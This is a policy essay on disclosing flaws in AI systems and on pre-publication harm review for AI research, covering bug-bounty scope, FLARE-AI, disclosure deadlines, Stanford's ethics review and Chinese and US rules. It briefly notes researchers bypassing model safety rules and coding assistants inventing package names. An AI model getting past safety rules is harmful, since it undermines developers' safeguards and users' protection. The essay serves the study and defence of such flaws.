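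A researcher who tests a commercial AI system may break its terms of service. Security researchers can usually examine a program on their own computers, but most leading AI models run on the developer's machines, so the developer can close a researcher's account or threaten legal action. USENIX told authors submitting to its 2025 security conference to justify any breach of such terms in their papers, but a justification that satisfies reviewers doesn't protect the researcher from the developer.

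### What developers promise

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that develop their own models, only 8% had no channel. The survey ended in August 2025, and policies were changing quickly, so the current figures are probably somewhat higher.

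The companies that mentioned AI mostly wanted reports of familiar security problems. The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be private | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its public interface | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting past a model's safety rules | 3 | 8 |
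| False statements presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for exclusions. Google said that getting past a model's safety rules affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that it could not fix directly. These limits are sensible for a programme that pays for each repairable flaw, and some companies take the excluded reports through a separate channel. But Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, whereas companies concentrated on technical flaws. Reports about the problems people encounter most often are therefore among the least likely to be accepted.

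Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI offered some legal protection, usually called a safe harbour, to researchers who followed the rules. Only 18% of the other policies did. About two-thirds also included commitments on response times, though across the whole sample these ranged from a fixed period to "as soon as possible".

Anthropic's approach to disclosure depends on whose product has the flaw. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company promises to take all good-faith reports seriously and evaluate them promptly. In its terms on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports, it supports researchers' right to publish but tells them to reveal nothing until it has confirmed in writing that they may. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it sets the deadline for disclosure itself. There are good reasons for the difference, since a flaw in a model may take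 longer to fix, but it gives Anthropic much more control over when flaws in its own products are disclosed than it gives to others over theirs.

### Do researchers warn developers first?

Published papers rarely mention warning developers about flaws in their AI systems. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology, and none reported telling a developer before publication. Many had tested old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so there was often little for a company to fix. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not report telling the developer either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built for offensive security research. About nine of the teams had bypassed a model's safety rules during their work, and none explicitly reported telling the provider.

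Some of these authors may have sent a warning without mentioning it in their papers. Security researchers tend to report such warnings. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, and 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The comparison with AI papers is rough because many of the 1,154 had no specific flaw to report, so 22% understates the real rate of compliance.

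Security conferences also give authors a reason to state in their papers that they warned the party responsible for a flaw. In 2025, USENIX expected authors to tell that party as soon as they discovered the flaw, because an attacker might find it while they were writing the paper. If they had told nobody by submission and could not show that the delay was in people's interest, reviewers could reject the paper or demand revisions.

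Reports of flaws don't always reach someone who will act on them. Piao and colleagues describe a team that reported a flaw affecting several companies' language software but received little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gives a more recent example. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and a list of the invented names could help an attacker. In April 2026 the researcher sent the list to PyPI, a large public collection of packages, and to a security company, and both reviewed it. npm, another collection, no longer accepted outside reports at its security mailbox, and its support page pointed to a paid reporting scheme unsuited to academic work. The current version of the paper leaves out any name an outsider could register, but earlier versions that printed some of these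 names are still public.

### Standard reports and legal protection

In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed three remedies: a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers; disclosure programmes at AI companies that cover many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action; and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends much the same and describes how a coordination centre could work. Reports would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags relevant to them. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity.

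Longpre and colleagues have since built a version of the shared form, FLARE-AI. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The number of questions ranged from seven to 53, and researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often had to enter much the same information repeatedly. Many researchers did not know that the companies' channels existed.

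The FLARE-AI reporting form has up to 30 questions, depending on the flaw, and six are compulsory. Reporters can use it for social problems as well as security holes, and early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. They can then keep the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports.

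A shared form helps with flaws that affect many companies' models, but it can't make anyone fix them. There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending reports of an unfixed flaw to more people also makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI limits that risk by not storing reports centrally, but the recipients still have to keep them safe.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers, or close their accounts, for good-faith research that follows established disclosure practice. It is crucial that the company not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their terms at the time. Otherwise a researcher could lose her protection just when her findings embarrassed the company. Requiring a prompt private report would help to distinguish researchers from criminals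 who claim to be researchers, since few criminals would want to send one.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems have also become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, which is straining the disclosure procedure that AI researchers hoped to borrow. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Fewer than 3% named an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so the actual share found by AI is unknown.

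A 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that flaws are hard to find, so nobody else is likely to discover the same one during the wait. By one older estimate, other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, which implies a chance of about 1.4% within 90 days. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast (a hypothetical figure), the chance would be about 13%, and cutting the wait to 30 days would reduce it to about 5%.

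In November 2026, Google and Anthropic, two of the most active finders of vulnerabilities, shortened their disclosure deadlines for this reason. Google's dates are in Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026), and Anthropic's new limits are in its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| Finder | Current deadline | New deadline |
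|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 |
| Anthropic, critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days for reports from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days for reports from January 2027 |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the people responsible are making progress, and sets a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already using.

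Google and Anthropic disagree about the value of withholding technical details after a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full details, to give users time to install the patch. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) argues that such a delay now offers little protection, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Demonstrations support this argument, but records of real attacks don't yet. Lbath and colleagues found that when attackers used a newly published flaw, the median time before the US government listed it as exploited stayed at two to five days from 2022 to 2026. Either way, 30 days is too short for many organisations, which can take more than six months to update 90% of their machines.

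It is also unclear whether companies can meet the new deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, another programme that reports flaws, allows 120 days, and the median repair has taken between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. At that pace, well over half of these flaws would become public before they were repaired under a 30-day rule. But these repair times are close to the limit, which suggests that companies use whatever time they get. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and in 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system.

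Volunteers who maintain free software are in a much harder position. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Lbath and colleagues, using nearly identical totals, report that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that outside security firms had checked first, but only 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The firms may have checked the more serious flaws, and some reports were probably too recent for a fix, so checking alone may not explain the gap. But false reports do burden maintainers. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, proved valid.

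Checking everything first creates a different delay. Anthropic's models had produced about 38,000 candidate flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% as real, but Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of those to maintainers. Some were duplicates, and Anthropic tries not to send maintainers more than they can handle. But the deadline starts only when a maintainer receives a report, so nobody is working on the flaws still in the queue, and an attacker with a similar model could find them. Well-staffed projects may prefer to risk false reports. While Anthropic was checking and reporting its first flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more ways to crash the program, and Mozilla encouraged the company to send everything without checking each one.

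Anthropic has also struggled to keep its own deadline. In about June 2026 the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had gone unpublished for more than 90 days and that 168 more would pass that mark within a month. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November that Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days for overdue serious flaws and would start publishing unrepaired ones in January 2027. If it keeps postponing, companies will stop taking its deadlines seriously. But a deadline works by embarrassing companies that could have fixed a flaw and chose not to. It does much less when the maintainer is a volunteer with two hundred reports and a full-time job, and publishing on time would then expose the project's users without speeding up the repair. Lbath and colleagues therefore advise finders to send only confirmed flaws with a proposed patch,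 and funders to pay for reviewing and repairing flaws before paying to find more.

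## What would a harm assessment before submission look like?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018), 26 researchers from universities, companies and civil-society groups suggested exploring risk assessments before publication for AI research in "technical areas of special concern". They also suggested exploring central licensing of access and sharing arrangements that favour safety. They wanted researchers to contact the people affected whenever a harmful use was foreseeable. One of the attacks they expected was impersonation with synthetic speech.

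Later proposals add details such as what authors should write, who should read it and what can happen to the paper afterwards. Most are untested, but Stanford University has tried one on 41 grant proposals.

### What authors write

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about the context of their work and regularly discuss possible harms with colleagues. Research leaders should review projects for harm early and praise people who find problems. Conferences and journals should judge how well a paper discusses its consequences and send risky papers to a separate review.

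The extra reporting covers the size and purpose of the contribution, its possible consequences, and the computing power the work used, which indicates how much a criminal would have to spend to train a similar model. Partnership on AI wants authors to focus on what their paper adds, and to write more if it adds more. They could cite someone else's discussion of the same technology for a small improvement, but would write their own for a breakthrough.

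The rule would spare readers many generic warnings, but a small improvement can make a harmful technology practical. Partnership on AI leaves such cases to the separate review. The rule also gives authors a reason to understate their contribution, though they have a stronger reason to emphasize it if they want their paper accepted.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* divides the people a project could affect into direct stakeholders, such as participants and the maintainers of the software under study, and indirect ones, such as users and the public. Researchers also list attackers who might misuse the results. The guide recommends doing this analysis at least twice, first when the team sets its goals and again when it designs the study in detail.

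One of the guide's worked examples is a tool that finds flaws in the software connecting small devices to the internet. The analysis covers the software's maintainers, the device makers and their customers, as well as attackers who could use the tool on other products. The guide covers only how to identify stakeholders and the risks they face, so authors still have to weigh those risks against the benefits.

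*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, includes a ten-question form for companies developing advanced AI. In one question, the team imagines that the release caused a catastrophe and explains how. If any explanation is at least somewhat plausible, the team should consider other ways to release the work. Another question, similar to one Shevlane and Dafoe suggest, is what would happen if every group released this kind of work. The form ends with a proposal for what to release, to whom, when, how and why.

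Wasil and colleagues suggest defining a catastrophe as an incident that kills 1,000 people or costs $1 billion. Fraud with cloned voices could cost more than $1 billion in total even if no single incident came close to that amount, so a team would need a lower threshold to catch ordinary misuse.

### Who decides, and what they can decide

Wasil and colleagues propose that each company set up a review board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read the abstract and skim each paper, exempting those that clearly needed no review. They would have a limited time, perhaps two weeks, to examine the rest and advise the company's leaders to publish, publish with changes or not publish. OpenAI had listed only 18 publications for 2022, so they expected a board to fully review three to ten papers at the publishing rate of the time.

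Board members who work for the company may hesitate to oppose a release its leaders want, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that these members could face retaliation. The board would also consider the company's commercial interests, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it withheld research out of caution or to protect trade secrets. Reviewers from outside the company would help with both problems.

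Partnership on AI wants a separate group to assess risky papers because judging harm takes different expertise from judging technical merit. It also warns against relying only on the risks authors report, since that would reward authors for hiding the worst ones.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a committee that would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. Before withholding anything, the committee would have to state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, what could reduce it, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. It would choose from four levels of disclosure.

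| Level | What the authors release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation tools and results |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, minus sensitive details such as weights, prompts or methods of attack |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted people who agree to conditions |
| L3: delayed release | The reason for the delay now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

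The levels are not strictly ordered by severity, since a one-month delay may inconvenience readers less than permanent controlled access. Authors may also need different levels for different parts of a project.

The same proposal sorts research into four tiers by how much depends on its claims. Exploratory work would need only labelled conjectures, a record of uncertainties and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Empirical work that guides other research would also need an analysis plan, full reporting of failures and the materials for a replication. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need independent testing. The full set of obligations, including a standing committee that keeps minutes, would apply only to claims used to justify deploying a system or making policy. These tiers suit safety research, where a false claim can itself be dangerous. They would be a poor guide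 to the voice-cloning paper, which makes no safety claim but could still help fraudsters.

The proposals also differ on what should happen by default. Under the disclosure ladder, work is public unless the committee completes every part of its case for withholding it. Wasil and colleagues would instead delay publication by default for findings that might be dual-use. A team would timestamp its paper and store it in an encrypted repository, then publish when another group released something similar or a set time had passed. The team could appeal if it thought earlier publication would do more good than harm.

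Robert Hooke similarly established his claim to the law of springs by first publishing it as an anagram. The team would probably still have to share the credit with the second group, and someone would have to judge whether the two results were similar enough. Secrecy by default might suit a company with a few very sensitive findings, but at a conference, where most papers are harmless, it would delay a lot of good work whenever reviewers were unsure.

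### What happened at Stanford

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. A university institute that funds AI research would not release a grant until the applicants had completed the review. Applicants wrote roughly a page on the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, then had to explain how the project would reduce those risks. The organisers added this last requirement because early applicants had named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

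At least two academics read each proposal the institute wanted to fund, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. The panel could recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

The panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Its members raised risks that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small proposals, including 18 of the 25 that needed no response. They were much better at identifying risks than at addressing them, since their feedback offered specific remedies only six times.

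Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those the panel had asked to respond, 67% said so. That is only slightly higher, so much of the effect may have come from writing the statement and reading the comments. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required.

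The effects reported in interviews with 16 researchers were more modest. Four could name a specific change to their project, and one of them was considering making privacy the central research question. Six expected the review to influence later decisions, and five saw no effect. The last said the panel's advice might have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data.

These results show that researchers will tolerate a review and that some will change their plans, but not how much harm the review prevented. The researchers reported on themselves, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because it included the review.

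Some of the remedies were also weak. One team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After discussions with the panel, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That might influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

### A combined procedure

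The European Union already screens research grants in stages. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, every applicant to the Horizon 2020 funding programme completed an ethics checklist. For one group of grants, staff then decided which proposals needed a full screening. At least two outside experts did the screening, and serious or complex cases went on to a deeper assessment. A large funder can therefore run such a system. But this one covered research ethics in general, so it provides little evidence of how well screening would catch misuse of AI.

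The same structure could work for AI papers, with parts from the other proposals.

| Step | What happens | Main sources | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Authors answer a few questions, and someone outside the project checks the answers against the abstract | Partnership on AI, Wasil and colleagues, EU grants | In regular use for EU grants, but not with these questions |
| Fuller assessment | Authors describe who could be harmed, what the work adds and what would reduce the harm | Partnership on AI, the stakeholder guide, Bernstein and colleagues | Stanford's trial |
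| Outside review | Two people respond within two weeks | Bernstein and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues | Stanford's trial, except the time limit |
| Decision | Publish, redact, delay, restrict access, warn those affected or stop | Brundage and colleagues, Partnership on AI, the disclosure ladder | Teams have used these options, but not through this procedure |
| Record and appeal | A public log lists what the authors withheld, and anyone can challenge it | The disclosure ladder's committee | None |

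*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a small test in which the author scored eight papers on how well they followed its principles, and a second person scored three of them with similar results. But nobody has tried the committee, log or appeal it proposes.

Most of the screening questions can come from Partnership on AI's list of features that call for extra scrutiny:

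- Does the work help people impersonate someone, or imitate human abilities?
- Does it make some activity possible on a much larger scale?
- Does it involve vulnerable communities or legally protected traits?
- Could its applications violate people's rights or weaken public institutions?
- Is it a major advance in a contentious area, or a radical departure from existing methods?

A "yes" would only mean that the paper needs a fuller assessment. The number of papers that need one largely determines how much time reviewers would spend. Bernstein and colleagues thought that if staff or junior researchers screened proposals first, the faculty panel could skip about half of them. Skipping half would not be nearly enough for a large conference. Suppose two reviewers each spent four hours on every fuller assessment. The reviews would take about 123,000 hours if half of the 30,709 submissions to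 NeurIPS in 2026 needed one, and about 12,300 hours if only 5% did.

The questions would therefore have to clear nearly every paper, and some harmful ones would get through. Organisers could estimate how many by fully assessing a random sample of the cleared papers. Asking everyone the same specific questions might also produce more consistent results than the ethics flags at NeurIPS, but nobody has tested this.

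### The voice-cloning paper, step by step

Suppose the best free tool needs a minute of clear speech to copy a voice, and the university team's new method needs five seconds. The team plans to post a preprint, release its code and weights, and open a web page where visitors can clone any voice they upload. It begins the assessment in early April, a month before the NeurIPS deadline.

The team answers "yes" to the question about impersonation. A colleague from another department reads the abstract, agrees, and sends the paper on for a fuller assessment. If the team had instead written about transcribing speech with less electricity, it would probably have answered "no" to every question and could have submitted the paper the same day.

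The team writes two pages for the fuller assessment. The method would mainly benefit patients who have lost their speech and have only a short recording of their old voice. The main harm is fraud. Criminals can already copy the voice of anyone who has a minute of speech online, so the team concentrates on what the new method adds. It needs only five seconds of speech, about the length of a voicemail greeting, so criminals could now copy the voices of people who have never posted a recording.

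The team estimates that a skilled programmer would need several weeks and $30,000 of computing to rebuild the model from the paper. With the weights, anyone could run it on a laptop. Besides the patients and fraud victims, the team lists others who could be affected, including voice actors, banks that identify customers by voice, and researchers who build detectors.

One outside reviewer works on speech technology and the other studies fraud. They notice that the web page would be even easier to misuse than the weights, because visitors would not have to install anything. The draft also names three commercial voice-recognition products, all used by banks, that accepted the cloned speech. The fraud researcher wants the team to keep the method secret for a year. The speech researcher thinks this would achieve little, because they expect another group to find the method within months.

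The reviewers and the team settle on a different decision for each part of the work.

| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The three vulnerable products | Warn their makers and the banks at once | They can add another identity check |
| The paper | Delay the preprint for eight weeks after the warning | The banks have agreed to use the time |
| The products' names | Redact from the first public version | They would help criminals choose targets, and readers can follow the science without them |
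| The code and weights | Restrict to vetted detector builders and clinics | These make misuse much cheaper |
| The web page | Stop, and post samples from consenting speakers instead | Samples demonstrate the method without offering it to everyone |

The project itself goes ahead because it has a real benefit and the team can reduce much of the added risk. Stopping would be easier to justify if the method's main advantage were evading detectors.

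The delay is only a small disadvantage for the team, which can still submit to NeurIPS in May and post the preprint in the summer. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of the paper to protect its claim to the discovery.

Once the preprint is out, the team records in a public log that it has withheld the code and weights. It also records who made the decision and that they will reconsider in a year, or sooner if someone releases a comparable model. In November another group releases one, and a researcher who was denied access appeals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* requires at least half of the appeal committee to be new to the case. The committee finds that the restriction no longer protects anyone, and the team releases the code and weights.

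Other reviewers might reasonably have decided differently. The estimate of $30,000 could be wrong, and the banks might not finish in eight weeks. But the team had planned to release everything, and the assessment led it to make separate decisions and give reasons that others could challenge.

### When to assess

By April the voice-cloning team could still decide what to release, but it had already built the method. If the team had assessed harms earlier, it might have designed the system to put an inaudible marker in every recording, which would have made fakes easier to detect. But at that stage the team would have known less about how well the method worked.

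| Stage | What the team knows | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The goal and the likely uses | The topic, the goal and whether to start |
| Funding | The plan, the data and the partners | The design, the data, the partners and the tests |
| Draft | What the method does and how well | Further tests, safeguards, wording and release |
| Submission | Nearly everything about the method | Wording and release, unless a preprint is already out |

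Funding is a good time to influence a project because the researchers need the money and usually haven't done the work yet. But a proposal may not reveal the danger, as the NSA discovered when it approved the grant that helped to produce RSA. Six of the 16 researchers interviewed at Stanford were too early in their projects to name anything the review had changed. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for updates in the annual reports that grant holders already write, which would catch some projects that had changed direction.

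Wasil and colleagues encourage researchers to contact the review board when they first plan a project, particularly before a large training run. The board would still review the finished paper. Under the stakeholder guide, authors also repeat the analysis.

Researchers could sensibly write a short assessment with the funding application and a fuller one when they have a complete draft. Many teams have no grant tied to a particular paper, so they would need to do the first assessment when they plan the project. Submission is too late to begin, because they may already have posted the paper and have little time to change anything before the deadline. At that point, a conference could ask whether they had done an assessment and what they had decided.

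### Objections

Researchers are poor at predicting how other people will use their work, and filling in a form won't make them better at it. An assessment can still help them identify familiar dangers that take no unusual foresight to see, such as the use of voice cloning for fraud. The Stanford panel often saw risks that applicants had missed.

The procedure is much weaker for general methods, such as a new way of training neural networks. A paper on such a method might pass the screening and later do more harm than anything the reviewers had stopped. Researchers at Stanford also wanted more help in judging how serious a risk was and whether the benefits outweighed it. An outside reviewer can improve that judgment, but it will still be partly a guess.

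How long an assessment takes depends on the paper. One engineer at Stanford described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, which is little compared with the months a project takes. Reviewers' time is scarcer because researchers get more credit for writing papers than for reviewing them. Partnership on AI suggests a shared database of experts, but notes that specialists from other fields may need payment. A two-week limit would also need a rule for late reviews, because if the paper could go ahead after the deadline, an overworked board would in effect approve it without reading it.

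The larger loss could be research that never happens. The stakeholder guide warns that criminals and hostile states face no ethics review, so defenders could fall behind if researchers become afraid to study attacks. Some of the Stanford engineers had similar worries about giving a panel the power to reject proposals. One thought that ethical concerns about a result could make it even more important to investigate.

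Bernstein and colleagues reply that rejected applicants can seek money elsewhere. That answer works for one university programme but, as they partly acknowledge, would be much weaker if every funder adopted the same review. This limitation is a good reason to reject proposals only in extreme cases and to allow appeals. In the survey, nobody moderately or strongly disagreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal.

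Researchers may resent a review even when it doesn't block their work. One at Stanford answered the panel twice and felt the second response was "busy work" that would not change the project. Another, whose team was studying sea levels, had a better experience. The panel asked how the team would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, and accepted the researcher's explanation that living near the ice did not necessarily mean a greater rise in sea level. Partnership on AI expects resentment when reviews are slow, decisions seem arbitrary or authors have no examples to follow. Organisers can fix much of this, though some researchers will still think other people's misuse is not their responsibility.

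An assessment can also become a box-ticking exercise. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that this has already happened to some ethics reviews of research involving people, and proposes examining projects afterwards as well. In AI, a later review could compare the harms that authors predicted with those that occurred, and organisers could use the results to improve the questions. The Stanford requirement to commit to specific remedies should also help, because someone can check later whether the team kept its promises, and copied text would be easier to spot than in a general discussion of risks.

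Approval might make people less careful. A company could advertise that its model had passed a harm assessment, or the voice-cloning team might ignore new evidence because the reviewers had cleared the paper. One Stanford researcher doubted that a panel should have much authority if it suffered no consequences for approving something harmful. Naming the reviewers in the log would give them some responsibility, but might make them too cautious. The log could at least list what the reviewers considered, without describing the work as safe.

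Finally, a thorough list of possible misuses could give criminals ideas. Partnership on AI suggests requiring the full list for the review but redacting parts before publication. Authors would then have to trust the reviewers to keep the redacted parts secret. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, so five people would have about a 2.5% chance of leaking it, and 100 people about 39%. (They give 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that nobody leaks it.) Showing the full list to a small panel therefore adds little risk, but circulating it to a whole conference committee could add a lot.

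Google's proof that it had a secret quantum attack encouraged others to look for one, and an entry in the public log could have the same effect. For an ordinary voice-cloning model, the entry would reveal little that the paper did not. But if knowing that a result exists is hazardous, the committee may have to delay the entry too, and let an outside reviewer hold a sealed copy until it is safe to publish.

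## Who could require such an assessment, and on what authority?

The voice-cloning team chose to do an assessment. It could have posted the preprint, code and weights in April instead, and a team that expected an unwelcome answer probably would have. Such a team will do an assessment only if someone makes it a condition of getting something the team needs.

In 2019 Crootof asked who should weigh the risks of a piece of research: the team, its institution, an independent board, a government or an international organisation. She thought different kinds of harm might need different reviewers. The table compares six bodies that could require an assessment.

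| Body | What it controls | What it could refuse | How authors could avoid it | What it has tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Jobs, degrees, facilities | Permission to start a project | Let a co-author elsewhere release the work, or move to a company | IRBs; Stanford's review of AI proposals |
| Funders | Money, usually before the work starts | A grant or its next instalment | Use company money, or none | EU ethics screening; US rules on pathogens |
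| Conferences and journals | Prestige | Acceptance | Post a preprint or try another venue | Ethics reviews at NeurIPS and security conferences |
| Preprint servers | Quick access to readers | A listing | Use another server or a personal website | arXiv restricts some types of paper, but not because of possible harm |
| Companies | Staff, computing power, models | Any release | Resign or leak | Internal reviews, partly for commercial reasons |
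| Governments | The law | Whatever the courts allow | Publish from another country | China reviews projects; the US has held back models |

A university can see a project early, but it competes for staff with universities that require less review. Many AI papers also have authors at several institutions, and each institution could assume that another had done the review.

Funders have the simplest authority, because nobody is entitled to a grant. Crootof suggested that government contracts and charitable grants could require a thorough risk assessment, as Stanford's institute did with its grants. This works only for researchers who need the money, and many company researchers don't.

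Conferences already reject a few papers on ethical grounds, including four at NeurIPS in 2020. Security conferences have sometimes accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page, but one researcher told Hantke and colleagues that readers often miss the statement because the preprint doesn't include it.

arXiv could not examine 40,000 papers a month for possible misuse. It could, however, ask authors to declare whether they had done an assessment and who had read it. That would take a minute, and a university could discipline an author who lied.

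A company has the most control over its researchers because it employs them and owns the models. But someone has to make the company do the assessment, and the DeepMind case suggests that a company left to itself may use its reviews to protect its lead. Crootof mentions legal liability as one way to apply that pressure. If developers had to pay for the harm their technology caused, they would have a reason to look for it in advance, whatever form the assessment took.

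### Would researchers accept it?

A rule is easier to enforce if the people it covers think it is reasonable. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the survey questions in September and October 2019.

Of these respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise review before publication (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). In the question, this meant a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. The question did not cover whether reviewers should be able to stop a paper, so the result shows support for discussion but provides little evidence about support for a veto.

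The same people wanted most research shared. 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. University and company researchers gave similar answers. In 2019, then, the norm of openness was much stronger for ideas than for weights, and an assessment that mostly restricted weights would have met less resistance than one that held back papers.

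Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents trusted institutions to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the score it got from the American public. The question was about AI in general, but the answers suggest that researchers would accept an assessment more willingly from a scientific society than from a security agency.

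The survey took place while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, three years before ChatGPT. Judging by the growth in submissions, most of today's AI researchers have probably joined the field since. The sample also leaned towards academics and less-cited researchers, and people interested in AI governance may have been more likely to reply. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more supportive of review, so opinion could have shifted as AI safety grew as a subject.

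### China reviews projects

China comes closest to requiring what the voice-cloning team did voluntarily. Its general rules on research ethics, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which Georgetown University's CSET translated in 2025, have been in force since December 2023. Universities, companies and other institutions must set up an ethics committee if they do sensitive research in fields such as AI, medicine or the life sciences. Applicants describe the risks, how they will control them, and in what form they will announce their results. A committee needs at least seven members, some of them from outside the institution, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision.

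On 3 April 2026 ten Chinese government departments issued further measures specifically for AI, which Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced the same day. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives an unofficial translation. The measures took effect immediately on a trial basis. They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order or health.

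Before a project starts, its head submits an application covering the algorithms, data sources, expected uses, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse, but can take longer for complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. Two members can handle a low-risk project by themselves. The committee generally checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. Institutions without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

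Three kinds of project also need a second review by government-appointed experts:

- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk.

The voice-cloning project would probably need only the ordinary review, unless officials thought that cloned voices could sway the public. Even in an ordinary review, the committee would have to consider fraud, because applicants must assess the risks of the technology's expected applications. American IRBs are told not to consider such effects. The team would also have to report any change in the risks, which might include discovering that five seconds of speech was enough to clone a voice.

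Neither set of Chinese rules has a separate step for papers. The rules affect papers indirectly, because a project the committee refuses should not produce any. For projects on the list of three, the experts also see how the team plans to announce its results.

Skipping a required review can lead to penalties, but much of the system is still being set up. In May 2026, gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, described a pilot programme that included helping institutions set up committees and turning their experience into technical standards.

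### The United States reviews models

The US government has concentrated on finished models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

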